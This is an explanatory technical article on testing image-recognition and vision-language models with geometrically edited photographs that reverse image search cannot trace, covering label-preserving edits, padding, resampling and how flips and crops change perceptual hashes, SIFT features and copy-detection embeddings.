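# Testing image recognition with flipped, skewed, cropped and zoomed pictures that reverse image search cannot trace

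## The edits, the classifiers and the search engines

Geometric edits, such as flips, skews, crops and zooms, change where the parts of a picture lie without changing their colours. They make it easy to test image recognition. A tester edits a photograph from the web until a reverse image search (a search with a picture as its query) no longer returns the original, then asks an AI model what the picture shows. If the model answers correctly, it presumably did not just find the photograph online and read the caption. How strong this evidence is depends on how the edits affect the model and the search engine.

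Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* describes an informal version of the test. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, tested how well o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, could work out where a photograph was taken. He re-saved a screenshot of each picture to strip its metadata (the hidden record of time and place that a camera may store in the file), and he flipped every picture to make it harder to match against Google Street View. He also zoomed far into two of the five. For a featureless plain near the Texas–New Mexico border, o3 named the right region and a point about 110 miles off. It correctly located a patch of rocks in Nepal. It placed some blades of Michigan grass in the Pacific Northwest, and it named the Mekong only as its fourth guess for a picture of the river that showed just a brown rectangle. Only the plain came from Street View. The other pictures were Alexander's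 own and had never been online, so a search could not have found them even unflipped, and he does not report running a search to check whether flipping the plain prevented a match.

### Edits as rules for moving pixels

Take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers. Number its columns 0 to 223 from the left and its rows 0 to 223 from the top. An affine edit sends the pixel at column x and row y to a new place:

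x′ = a·x + b·y + e

y′ = c·x + d·y + f

The numbers a, b, c and d form a 2-by-2 matrix, which can turn, slant, stretch or mirror the picture, and e and f then shift the result. Any such rule keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, wrote their rotations in this form, with the cosine and sine of the angle in the matrix and the origin at the picture's centre. Flips, skews and zooms use the same form with different numbers.

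| Edit | New column x′ | New row y′ |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | 223 − x | y |
| Vertical flip | x | 223 − y |
| 10-degree skew about the middle row | x + 0.176·(y − 111.5) | y |
| Central crop to 80% of each side, enlarged 1.25 times | 1.25·x − 27.9 | 1.25·y − 27.9 |

The flip is the cleanest of these. Column 0 goes to column 223, column 50 goes to column 173, and a repeat of the edit restores the original exactly. (Photographers sometimes call this a flop and keep "flip" for the upside-down version, so a test protocol should state which one it means.)

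A skew slides each row sideways in proportion to its distance from a fixed line. For a slant of 10 degrees, the ratio is tan 10°, or about 0.176, so a pixel 100 rows from the line moves about 17.6 pixels. If the bottom row is fixed, the top row moves 39 pixels, but if the middle row is fixed, the top and bottom rows each move just under 20 pixels in opposite directions.

A crop keeps one rectangle of the picture and discards the rest. Keeping 80% of each side leaves 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the area. Enlarging the crop by 1/0.8 = 1.25 times restores the original dimensions, and most people would call the two steps together zooming in. Zooming out scales the picture by a factor below 1 and leaves an empty border.

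The determinant of the matrix, a·d − b·c, gives the factor by which an edit changes areas. It is 1 for a skew, 1.25² = 1.5625 for the zoom and −1 for a flip. The minus sign means that the flip produces a mirror image, which no combination of turning, skewing and zooming can undo.

Affine edits also combine into a single affine edit, since their matrices multiply, but the order matters. Skewing a picture and then flipping it makes it lean the opposite way from flipping it and then skewing it. Some geometric edits are not affine. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a benchmark of 49 kinds of image edit, includes rotation, shear and general affine edits, but also perspective changes, which can make parallel lines converge, and elastic distortion, which bends straight lines.

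### Resampling and empty corners

A flip moves every pixel to another pixel's position. The skew and the zoom move most pixels to positions between those of the original grid, so the program has to calculate values for the new grid, which is called resampling. It usually works backwards from the output. In the 10-degree skew, for example, the output pixel in column 60, 100 rows below the fixed line, comes from column 42.37 of the original. There is no pixel there, so the program mixes 63% of column 42 with 37% of column 43. When an edit moves pixels both horizontally and vertically, the program mixes four neighbouring pixels. Engstrom and colleagues used this method, called bilinear interpolation. Each resampling softens fine detail a little, so it is better to multiply the matrices first and resample once.

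Resampling can itself affect the results of a recognition test. On the more visual of the two question sets that Saxena and colleagues used, the most damaging edit for every model was a resampling operation they call upsampling. They suspect that interpolation disturbs the fine local patterns that the models' image-reading parts rely on. A model that fails on a skewed picture may therefore be failing because of the blur from resampling rather than the slant.

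A 10-degree skew about the middle row pushes two thin triangles out of the frame and leaves two empty ones, which together cover about 4% of the picture. The empty triangles are usually filled with black pixels, though they can also be filled by reflecting the picture at its border. This filling is called padding. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly when they trained a classifier with one kind of padding and tested it with the other. Training on a random mix of the two did about as well as the better of the two results. They also tested whether their classifiers were failing only because parts of the picture had left the frame. They first put a black border around each picture so that nothing could fall outside, but the classifiers remained fragile.

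In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) avoided blank pixels in photographs by rotating them only in quarter turns. They could use any angle for handwritten characters on plain white, because white padding blends in. Skewing a photograph always leaves padding, but a crop can remove it. After the 10-degree skew, the central 82% of the width contains no padding, so a central crop to 80% removes both triangles of padding.

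### From a picture to an answer

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It receives the 224-by-224 picture as 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A neural network reduces these, layer by layer, to a much shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents the picture. A final layer converts the embedding into a score for each label, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

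Many current systems use a vision transformer, a network that first cuts the picture into square patches. If each patch is 14 pixels a side, a 224-by-224 picture has 256 patches. The 17.6-pixel slide in the skew example is therefore enough to move a detail into a different patch.

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text and replies in text. Typically, an image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, which a language model processes together with the text to produce the reply. Saxena and colleagues write the reply as M(I, Q), for image I and question Q, and add a function that extracts the chosen option from it. This is trivial for multiple choice, but with free answers somebody has to decide whether "a herding dog" counts as "German shepherd", and that decision can change the score as much as a mild edit to the picture does.

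Some of these models can also run programs on the picture before they answer. Simon Willison gave o3 a photograph and watched it write Python code to crop out a car's number plate, then zoom in on the area around it. A tester who gives such a model an edited picture cannot assume that it works only from that version, because it could in principle flip the picture back.

A tester usually hopes to find invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the input is edited. In symbols, a model f is invariant to an edit T if f(T(x)) = f(x) for every picture x. An invariant classifier can still be wrong, since one that answers "dog" to every picture meets this definition. Invariance also depends on which output f stands for, because the embedding can change considerably without changing the label, as long as the same class scores highest. Qiu and colleagues compared the embeddings of written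 characters before and after rotation in four image encoders. The embeddings stayed close for rotations of up to about 30 degrees and moved further apart as the angle grew, fastest in an encoder called DINOv2.

Little of this invariance comes from the design of the network. Convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier, apply the same small filters at every position, so shifting the picture shifts the network's internal map with it. This property is called equivariance, meaning that the output changes in step with the input. Qiu and colleagues point out that vision transformers do not have it built in. They must learn most of their tolerance from training.

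One way to supply it is augmentation, which means training on randomly edited copies of the training pictures. Random crops were already part of standard training for the photograph classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues studied. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, 2020), a study of how reflection changes the statistics of pictures, describes mirror flips as just as routine. A classifier may therefore have been trained on many thousands of flips and crops before anyone tests it with one. Skews are probably rarer in training, which makes them more informative than flips or crops for testing a model on unfamiliar edits.

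A model should not always give the same answer after a picture is edited. For example, flipping a picture changes the correct answer if the question is which side of the road the cars drive on. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models with shifts, padding and 30-degree rotations that leave the content easy for a person to recognise, but it makes a partial exception for questions about spatial relations.

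### From a picture to a match

A reverse image search engine also reduces a picture to a short code, but for a different purpose. TinEye, a specialised engine, computes a "fingerprint" of the query picture and compares it with the fingerprint of every picture in its index, which it builds by crawling the web. It looks for an exact match, meaning a copy of the same photograph. According to TinEye, the engine finds copies that someone has cropped, resized, recoloured or slightly rotated. TinEye does not list mirroring among these edits. It also says the engine "cannot recognize the contents of any image", so the engine may find a photograph of a dog on forty websites without identifying the animal as a dog.

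Google says Lens compares the objects in a picture with other images and ranks those images by similarity and relevance. It may identify a dog as probably 95% German shepherd and 5% corgi, and show only German shepherds. These results are visual matches, which are different photographs that look similar. An edited picture can lose its exact match and still bring up visual matches with the right name on them, so the edit may not hide the answer.

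Also, a failed search shows only that the engines used could not trace the picture on that day. In *No Exact Matches Found*, Hunter (2026) searched for a photograph from Donetsk in Ukraine. Google Lens found no exact matches, but the Russian engine Yandex found the same file in three sizes on several websites.

Chatbots offer another way to find the original picture. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports a test of seven chatbots on ten news photographs. Most seemed to describe the picture in words, search the web for those words, and refine the search as they went. Perplexity identified a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia this way, starting from a number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy water. The method can fail because one description fits many pictures. One chatbot mistook a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco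 for one shelled in Ukraine. But a description of a picture can still be accurate after an edit that stops its fingerprint from matching. A flood photograph that has been flipped and skewed still shows a flood, although any number plates in it read backwards. GPT-5 occasionally seemed to run a true reverse image search as well.

Reverse image search matches copies of a picture, while a classifier recognises what the picture shows, so an edit can defeat one without defeating the other. After a modest crop, TinEye may still find the copy and the model may still name the dog. A small rotation may defeat only the classifier, because TinEye tolerates slight rotations, while Engstrom and colleagues found that they can change a classifier's label. A heavy zoom into a lawn can defeat both because it leaves too little to match or recognise. The test needs edits that defeat the search but leave enough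 in the picture for a correct answer. There is no reason to expect a fixed angle or percentage to do this for every picture.

### Who chooses the edit, and when

The same 10-degree skew can be used in an adversarial or a non-adversarial test. In a non-adversarial test, the tester fixes the edits in advance or draws them at random from a stated range, without looking at the model's answers. Saxena and colleagues did this by setting the strength of each edit beforehand and fixing the random choices for each picture, so that every model was tested on the same edited pictures. The result shows how well a model performs on such edits when nobody is trying to fool it.

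In an adversarial test, the tester tries edits on the model and keeps those that make it fail. Engstrom and colleagues define an adversarial example as a picture that looks similar to the original but gets a different label from the classifier. Most earlier work had produced such pictures by changing pixel values very slightly. Engstrom and colleagues needed only rotations and shifts, and they could find ones that worked from the classifier's answers, without access to its inner workings. The result of an adversarial test shows how badly a model can do within a range of edits, which can be far worse than its average over the same range.

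Someone who tries six crops of a picture on a chatbot and posts only the one that produced a silly answer has run an adversarial test, even if they didn't mean to. Readers can learn little from that answer about how the chatbot handled the other five crops.

In the test with untraceable pictures, the tester keeps editing a picture until the search engine fails to find it, so the test is adversarial towards the search engine. It is non-adversarial towards the model only if the tester chooses the edits before seeing any of the model's answers. Even then, the pictures that pass are not a random sample of edited pictures. Some had to be cropped heavily before the search engine failed, which left less in them to recognise, so the model's score partly reflects how well the search engine traces edited pictures.

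## Choosing edits that leave the right answer unchanged

Suppose a tester turns a photograph of a house number 6 upside down and the model answers "9". The model has read the edited picture correctly, but the answer key still lists 6. An edit is label-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. If an edit is not label-preserving, an answer marked wrong may not be a model error.

Wrong answer keys can account for most of the errors a test reports. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five programs that produce pictures a classifier gets wrong, then asked people what the pictures showed. One program worked on house numbers with the digit 5. People accepted 90% of its pictures as house numbers but saw a 5 in only 9% of those. In the rest, the classifier was right not to answer "5". That program did not use flips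 or crops, but these can also make an answer key wrong.

### Flips

Whether a flip is safe depends on the question as well as the picture. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) treats flips as label-preserving for ordinary objects but potentially unsafe for digits and text. Flipping a road marking can change its correct label or leave it without one. *CeyMo* (2021), a collection of road-marking pictures, flipped arrows to get more examples of the rarer left arrow. It did not flip pictures with bus-lane, cycle-lane or "slow" markings, which lose their meaning when mirrored. A tester can correct the answer key for a flipped arrow, but no label is correct for a backwards "slow".

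A mirrored clock is still a clock, but it shows a different time. *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles, includes a rule for finding the mirrored time that amounts to subtracting the original time from 12:00, so 3:10 becomes 8:50. Only 6:00 and 12:00 stay the same.

Hands are a harder case because the picture may show no sign that it was flipped. A flipped left hand looks like an ordinary right hand, and Lin points out that left and right hands appear about equally often in photographs. The flip makes the answer "left hand" wrong, though "hand" is still correct.

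Flipping a medical picture can make it look like a sign of disease. A flipped version of a normal chest X-ray shows the heart on the right, as in a rare condition called dextrocardia, so a model that reports dextrocardia has described the flipped picture accurately. *PadChest* (2019), a large collection of chest X-rays, has 14 studies labelled dextrocardia and 37,871 labelled normal. Flipping also changes the right answer when a model has to tell left breasts from right ones. Yi, Lin and colleagues trained a network to do this in *Deep-Learning-Based Semantic Labeling for 2D Mammography* (2019). It scored about 0.75 when they flipped training pictures and 0.93 when they didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

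The wording of a question can also rule out a flip. *SIGMA* (2026), a method for locating the edited part of a picture, trains on pictures paired with editing instructions. About 5.7% of those instructions contained side-specific expressions such as "left" or "right", so *SIGMA* did not flip those pictures. A tester can search the questions for such words too, though the search would miss questions like "What time is it?", where flipping a picture of a clock can change the answer.

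### How a network spots a mirrored photograph

Even a photograph with no visible text can show signs of having been flipped. Lin calls the difference between a set of pictures and its mirror image "visual chirality", and measured it by training a network to tell originals from flipped copies. On pictures from a set of 700,000 Instagram photographs of people, the network was right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

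Some of that accuracy came from file compression. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, compresses a picture in blocks of up to 16 pixels a side. If the width is not a multiple of 16, the incomplete blocks are always at the right edge, so a flip moves them to the left. Maps of the regions that influenced the network's answers often highlighted the corners. Accuracy fell to 80% when Lin used random crops instead of whole pictures, and to 74% when Lin also used a text detector to remove pictures with writing in them.

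The remaining cues were mostly habits. People tend to wear watches on the left wrist, shirts button on a consistent side, and people hold phones in a particular way when they take mirror selfies. A network trained only on faces reached 81% accuracy. Among the faces Lin checked by hand, about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as the other way, and in more than two thirds of the portraits the eyes turned left. The network reached only 60% on a second collection of faces, so some of its cues were probably specific to the first.

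The network trained without text detected flips in general Flickr photographs with 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. But it had learned from pictures of people, and a network trained on landscapes might find other cues. A network that can detect a flip may still name the object correctly, which Lin did not test. Scoring flipped pictures separately is more sensible than assuming that a flip has no effect. Trimming the right edge to a width divisible by 16 before the flip removes the incomplete blocks, but not every trace. Cameras also interpolate colours from a grid of filters, and Lin found no width that stops the combination of this process and JPEG compression from revealing a flip.

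### Rotations, crops and zooms

The augmentation survey considers rotations of 1 to 30 degrees helpful in training for most classification tasks, but large ones usually unsafe, since a 6 can become a 9. Whole strings can change too. For example, "16" upside down reads "91". In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 342 strings with a well-defined reading after a half turn, and 68 pairs of pictures whose meaning may change. Seven of the nine vision-language models they tested read at least 89% of the rotated strings correctly. A tester still using the answers for the unrotated strings would have marked those readings as errors.

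A crop can remove the labelled object from a picture. In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) examined the random crops used in standard classifier training, which keep between 8% and 100% of a picture's area. About 8% of the crops from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train many classifiers, contained no part of the labelled object. Such crops add some noise to training, but a test picture cropped this way has no correct answer.

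A crop can also leave two equally good answers. Yun and colleagues describe a photograph labelled "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence. If a crop cuts away most of the ox, "barn" is the better answer. Many photographs have this problem before anyone edits them. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet pictures that researchers use for testing. They found several valid labels in 33.3% of them and a wrong original label in about 12%. When they accepted any valid label, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. A tester should therefore list the acceptable answers for each edited version as well as for the original photograph.

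The original label needs checking as well. Volkov and colleagues changed one snake from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after a reverse image search led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah. This search has to be done before the edits make the picture untraceable.

Zooming in can remove the surroundings needed to identify an object, even when the whole object stays in the picture. Volkov and colleagues give examples of tiny objects, such as a sock in a photograph of a fountain, that people can recognise only from their surroundings. When they cropped pictures tightly around the largest object, the accuracy of SigLIP2, a model trained on pictures with text, fell from 88.5% to 81.5%, and that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, fell from 91.4% to 80.6%. Lost context is probably not the only cause, since zooming also changes the object's size, which can itself reduce a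 classifier's accuracy.

Text can be part of that context. In 284 of the single-label pictures, the object could be identified only by reading text in the picture. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, got 91.6% of these right, compared with 76.0% of all single-label pictures. A flip or crop that makes the text unreadable removes the evidence for the label, even when the label itself is not a word.

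### Checking the edits

The most direct check is to show people the edited pictures without the originals. Riccio and Tonella had two people label each picture, with "not a house number" among the options, and included an obvious picture to catch anyone who was not paying attention. They discarded any picture if the two people disagreed about whether it belonged in the test. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used a similar design with 364 people, because automatic validators can check that a picture resembles the training data but not that its label is still correct. For edited photographs, each person should see only one version of each picture, because someone who has seen the whole dog will recognise its ear in a crop.

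Testers can also use human performance to set the range of an edit. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, showed about 2,000 people pictures with eight kinds of edit, such as blur and frost. They estimated how strong each edit could be before human performance suffered, and required that a model's accuracy not drop within that range either. They set a separate limit for consistency, meaning that the model gives the same answer before and after the edit. None of the eight edits was geometric, and the paper's scale of visible change suits blur and noise better than edits that move pixels. For skews, a tester could measure human accuracy directly at 5, 10, 20 and 30 degrees.

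Edits to small pictures need narrower limits. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang tested 24 kinds of edit, including skews and changes of scale, within set limits. They avoided pictures of about 30 pixels a side because even the smallest edits often distort them heavily.

A crop should contain the object's whole bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the object, plus a margin, because recognition can fail suddenly when a crop is too tight. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or coarsened pictures step by step until more than half of the participants failed to name the object. Human accuracy dropped sharply just past the smallest recognisable crop. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix found even sharper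 drops in networks. In many cases a network classified one crop correctly and failed on another that differed by a single row or column of pixels. Crops that tight would make a poor test of ordinary recognition.

The baseline should be the original picture, resampled and saved in the same way as the edited ones. Running the editing program with a skew of zero is not enough, because it doesn't blur the picture. Shifting the picture by half a pixel both horizontally and vertically works better, because it blurs the whole picture slightly without visibly moving it. If the model fails on this version too, the skew did not cause the failure.

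### What fills the corners

The "black canvas" test by Engstrom and colleagues, which adds a black border around each picture, helps separate the effect of moving a picture from the effect of losing its edges. They combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size, or about 3 pixels for the 32-by-32-pixel pictures in CIFAR-10, one of the two collections they used. They trained new classifiers on bordered pictures so that the border would be familiar.

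| Pictures | Setting | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Edges lost | 92.6% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Black canvas | 91.8% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet | Edges lost | 76.0% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet | Black canvas | 73.6% | 46.6% |

On CIFAR-10, keeping the edges reduced the loss from about 32 percentage points to 22, so missing edges may account for roughly a third of it. On ImageNet, the loss grew from about 13 points to 27 even though nothing had left the frame, so missing edges cannot explain the increase. However, the comparison is imperfect because the two settings use different trained classifiers.

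The comparison of black and mirrored corners used only CIFAR-10. Under random edits, the standard classifier's accuracy was 60.8% with black corners and 66.4% with mirrored ones. Classifiers trained on rotated and shifted pictures scored higher on the type of corner used in their training. The one trained with black corners scored 91.1% on black and 87.7% on mirrored, while the one trained with mirrored corners scored 88.4% on black and 91.1% on mirrored. When Engstrom and colleagues searched for the most harmful edit, the classifier trained with black corners scored 59.9% on black and 40.6% on mirrored, a much wider gap.

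The tester of a commercial model usually does not know how the developer filled the empty corners of skewed training pictures. The tester should therefore run the same skews with black corners, with mirrored corners and with the corners cropped away. If the scores differ much, the filling is affecting the result. Mirroring also risks adding backwards letters or a second tail to the picture.

### A street sign and a dog

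A test might include two photographs, each 1,200 pixels wide and 900 high. One shows a street-name sign, and the question is "What is the name of this street?" The other shows a dog on a lawn, and the question is "What breed is this dog?"

The dog's bounding box runs from column 300 to 840 and from row 180 to 810. Adding a margin of 10% of the box's size on every side extends it to columns 246 to 894 and rows 117 to 873. The crop must keep the photograph's 4:3 shape, or enlarging it would stretch the dog. The smallest permitted crop is therefore 1,008 by 756 pixels, or 84% of the photograph's width and height. The sign's box runs from column 420 to 900 and from row 300 to 420, and the same calculation gives a crop of 576 by 432 pixels, or 48% of the width and height.

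| Edit | Street sign | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | No: the letters would run backwards | Yes, if no writing is visible |
| Half turn | No: letters and digits can change | Only as a separate test: the breed is the same, but upside-down dogs are unusual |
| Skew | Up to 10 degrees: the letters look italic | Up to 10 degrees: the dog leans, but its height and its width along each row stay the same |
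| Smallest crop | 48% of each side | 84% of each side |
| Largest zoom | 2.1 times: the answer is in the letters | 1.2 times: the whole dog stays in view |
| Corners | Cropped away, never mirrored | Cropped away, or black and mirrored compared |

The 10-degree limit is a starting point, and the tester may widen or narrow it after the human check. A skew also moves the bounding box, so the tester has to recalculate the crop afterwards. For the dog, a crop of the smallest permitted size covering rows 117 to 873 still fits after a 10-degree skew about the middle row. Its left edge has to lie between about columns 75 and 133 to keep the whole dog and avoid the empty corners.

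A flip would be fine if the question about the sign were only "What object is this?", since a mirrored street sign is still a street sign. But the question asks for the street's name, so the tester should not flip the photograph. If a search engine still finds it after the strongest permitted skew and crop, the tester should use a different photograph.

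## Why an edited picture no longer matches its fingerprint

A search engine has to find copies of a photograph by comparing fingerprints rather than files, because saving a JPEG again can change nearly all of its bytes. The fingerprint must barely change when someone resizes or compresses the picture, but must differ between unrelated pictures. The main kinds are perceptual hashes, local features and learned embeddings, and a flip or crop affects each of them differently. Search companies say little about which they use, so a result for a named algorithm does not show what Google Lens or TinEye's website would find. That requires a test on the live engine.

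### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a short string of bits that a program computes from a picture so that similar pictures get similar strings. A common version of the difference hash, one of the simplest, converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to a grid of 9 columns and 8 rows. It compares each cell with the next one in its row and writes a 1 or a 0, depending on which is brighter. Eight comparisons in each of the eight rows give 64 bits.

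To compare two pictures, the program counts the bits in which their hashes differ. This count is the Hamming distance, which researchers often give as a share of all the bits. If the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold, the program reports a match. Resizing and compression rarely matter because each cell averages a large area, such as 15,000 pixels in a photograph of 1,200 by 900 pixels.

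A row of five cells is enough to show the effect of a flip. In this example, a bit is 1 if the left cell of a pair is brighter than the right.

| Row | Brightness, left to right | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 20, 40, 80, 60 | 0001 |
| Flipped | 60, 80, 40, 20, 10 | 0111 |

In the original row, only the 80 is brighter than the cell to its right, so only the last bit is 1. The two hashes differ in 2 of 4 bits. Unrelated pictures also differ in about half their bits, because each bit has about an even chance of matching. By this measure, the flipped row is no closer to the original than a random row would be.

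The flip reverses the order of the bits and swaps the 1s and 0s, because a cell that was brighter than its right-hand neighbour is now brighter than its left-hand one. The number of bits that change depends on the picture. The symmetrical row 10, 40, 80, 40, 10 has the hash 0011 before and after a flip. If a row brightens steadily from left to right, every bit changes, from 0000 to 1111. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, found both extremes among mirrored photographs with Blockhash, another hash based on the brightness of blocks. They point out that a distance of 100%, where every bit differs, is as unlikely by chance as 0%, so a search could reasonably count it as a match.

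A crop changes the hash because the program stretches the grid over whatever is left. In a photograph 900 pixels wide, each of the grid's nine columns covers 100 pixels. After a central crop to 80%, each column covers 80 pixels of the original. The first column used to cover pixels 0 to 100 and now covers pixels 90 to 170, most of which belonged to the second column. Even the middle column, which keeps its centre, shrinks from pixels 400–500 to pixels 410–490. Zooming in, which enlarges the crop to the original size, has almost the same effect on a perceptual hash as cropping alone, because the program shrinks every picture to the same grid.

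A skew also moves the contents of the cells. In a 224-by-224 picture, a 10-degree skew about the middle row shifts the top and bottom rows by about four fifths of a grid column. A bit changes only if the move changes which of two neighbouring cells is brighter. Bits from broad gradients, such as a sky that darkens towards one side, are therefore less likely to change than bits from busy detail.

Two widely used hashes, pHash and Facebook's PDQ, record patterns across the whole picture instead of comparing neighbouring cells. They use the discrete cosine transform, which describes a shrunken picture as a sum of wave patterns of different widths. Each bit is 1 if the strength of one pattern is above the median and 0 otherwise. PDQ uses a 16-by-16 set of patterns, giving 256 bits.

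Half of the patterns are symmetrical about the picture's vertical middle line, so a flip does not affect them. The other half are light on one side where they are dark on the other, so a flip reverses their sign. Because the median is usually close to zero, reversing the sign usually changes the bit. A flip therefore changes about half the bits in almost any picture. For mirrored photographs, McKeown and Buchanan found an average PDQ distance of 49.75%, with a standard deviation of only 2.3 percentage points.

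### Distances after a flip or a crop

McKeown and Buchanan edited 250,000 photographs from Flickr and compared each edited copy with its original. They also compared random pairs of unrelated photographs. The table gives the average share of hash bits that differed for pHash, PDQ and NeuralHash, which Apple presented in 2021 for recognising known illegal pictures.

| Comparison | pHash | PDQ | NeuralHash |
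|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pictures | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| Mirrored copy | 49% | 50% | 28% |
| Copy with 5% cropped from each edge | 17% | 33% | 6% |
| Whole picture enlarged 1.5 times | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Heavily compressed JPEG | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

With pHash and PDQ, mirroring a picture changes its fingerprint as much as replacing it with an unrelated picture would. The crop changes the fingerprint less, but still far more than enlargement or compression does. It affects PDQ about twice as much as pHash, probably because PDQ includes finer wave patterns, which the same small shift disturbs more.

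Two fingerprints match if the distance between them is within a threshold, which PDQ's developers suggest setting at 30 of the 256 bits, or about 12%. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ with this threshold on 225,887 pictures from Australian police investigations. When they converted pictures to another file format, 99.96% stayed within the threshold. Cropping away less than 5% of a picture pushed the distance past the threshold, and cropping away around 20% produced distances close to those between unrelated pictures. They note that Facebook did not design PDQ to cope with crops.

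NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a picture into 128 numbers. It then combines these numbers in 96 fixed ways, and each result sets one bit of the fingerprint, depending on whether it is positive or negative. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network from a Mac and ran it on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. A horizontal flip changed 29% of the bits on average, and a vertical flip changed 37%. Even a rotation of one degree changed more than 5%, though part of that change may come from the black used to fill the empty corners.

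McKeown and Buchanan say only that they mirrored pictures on the "x-axis", which could mean left to right or top to bottom. Their 28% for NeuralHash is close to the 29% for horizontal flips, so they probably mirrored left to right.

These figures describe particular versions. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public NeuralHash network was the first generation. Apple has since updated the algorithm and kept the details confidential. A later version could treat flips quite differently, since a developer can change how the network handles them just by adding flipped pairs to the training data.

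### Local features and mirror images

A perceptual hash describes the whole picture at once, so a crop disturbs the whole hash. Local features avoid this by describing many small patches separately. The best-known method, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), starts by finding keypoints, which are distinctive spots such as corners and blobs, and estimates a size and a main direction for each. It scales the patch around each keypoint to a standard size and rotates it so that its main direction always points the same way. It then divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each block, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers per patch.

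Rotating or enlarging a picture hardly changes these lists, because SIFT standardises the direction and size of every patch. Cropping removes the keypoints outside the rectangle but leaves most of the others unchanged. Skewing changes the lists more, because turning or scaling a slanted patch doesn't remove the slant. *Flip-Invariant SIFT for Copy and Object Detection* (Zhao and Ngo, 2013) shows a pair of pictures in which a large skew and change of scale left only six matching keypoints.

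Zhao and Ngo show mathematically that the usual ways of finding keypoints work equally well on a mirrored picture, so SIFT still finds the right spots. But it always lists the blocks from left to right and the eight directions clockwise. If a row of blocks reads A, B, C, D in the original, it reads D, C, B, A in the mirrored patch, and the directions within each block also run the other way round. The 128 numbers are roughly the same but in a different order, and the program compares them position by position. Turning the patch cannot restore the order. In one of Zhao and Ngo's examples, 181 of 484 keypoints matched after a change of scale, but only 24 did when they also flipped the picture.

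Some patches match by chance, so a program usually checks whether the matches fit together. If one picture is an edited copy of the other, a single affine rule, with the six numbers a to f, should move every matched point to its place in the other picture. A common method called RANSAC picks a few matches at random (three are enough), works out the rule that fits them and counts how many of the other matches fit it too. It repeats this many times and keeps the rule that fits the most matches. Chance matches rarely fit the same rule, so a large number of matches that do is good evidence that the two pictures share content.

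This geometric check can also fail when a picture is mirrored. Zhao and Ngo's version allowed only for a rotation, a shift and a change of size, so they needed a second formula that includes a flip.

### Embeddings trained on edited copies

Researchers can train a network on flipped pictures instead of designing a fingerprint that tolerates flips. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) describe a network called SSCD that they trained this way at Meta. At each training step, they made two randomly edited copies of each of 4,096 pictures, and the network turned every copy into a list of 512 numbers. The training rewarded similar lists for copies of the same picture and different lists for copies of different pictures. The edits included flips, crops, blur and colour changes, and some versions of SSCD also trained on rotations and on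 pictures with added text or emoji.

It helps recognition if all photographs of German shepherds have similar embeddings, but copy detection should place photographs of two different German shepherds far apart while keeping a photograph and its flipped copy close together. Pizzi and colleagues added a training term that pushes each picture away from its nearest unrelated neighbour. As they gave this term more weight, copy detection improved but the network classified ImageNet pictures less accurately.

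"A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection" tests SSCD on DISC21, a collection made for the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge. It has 1 million reference pictures and 50,000 queries, of which only 10,000 are edited copies of a reference picture. The score, micro average precision, is calculated from a single list of the proposed pairs from all queries, ranked by similarity. It reaches 100% only if every true pair ranks above every false one. SimCLR, a general-purpose network that also learns from edited copies, scored 13.1%. SSCD scored 56.8% when trained on the same pictures as SimCLR and 61.5% when trained on DISC21's training pictures.

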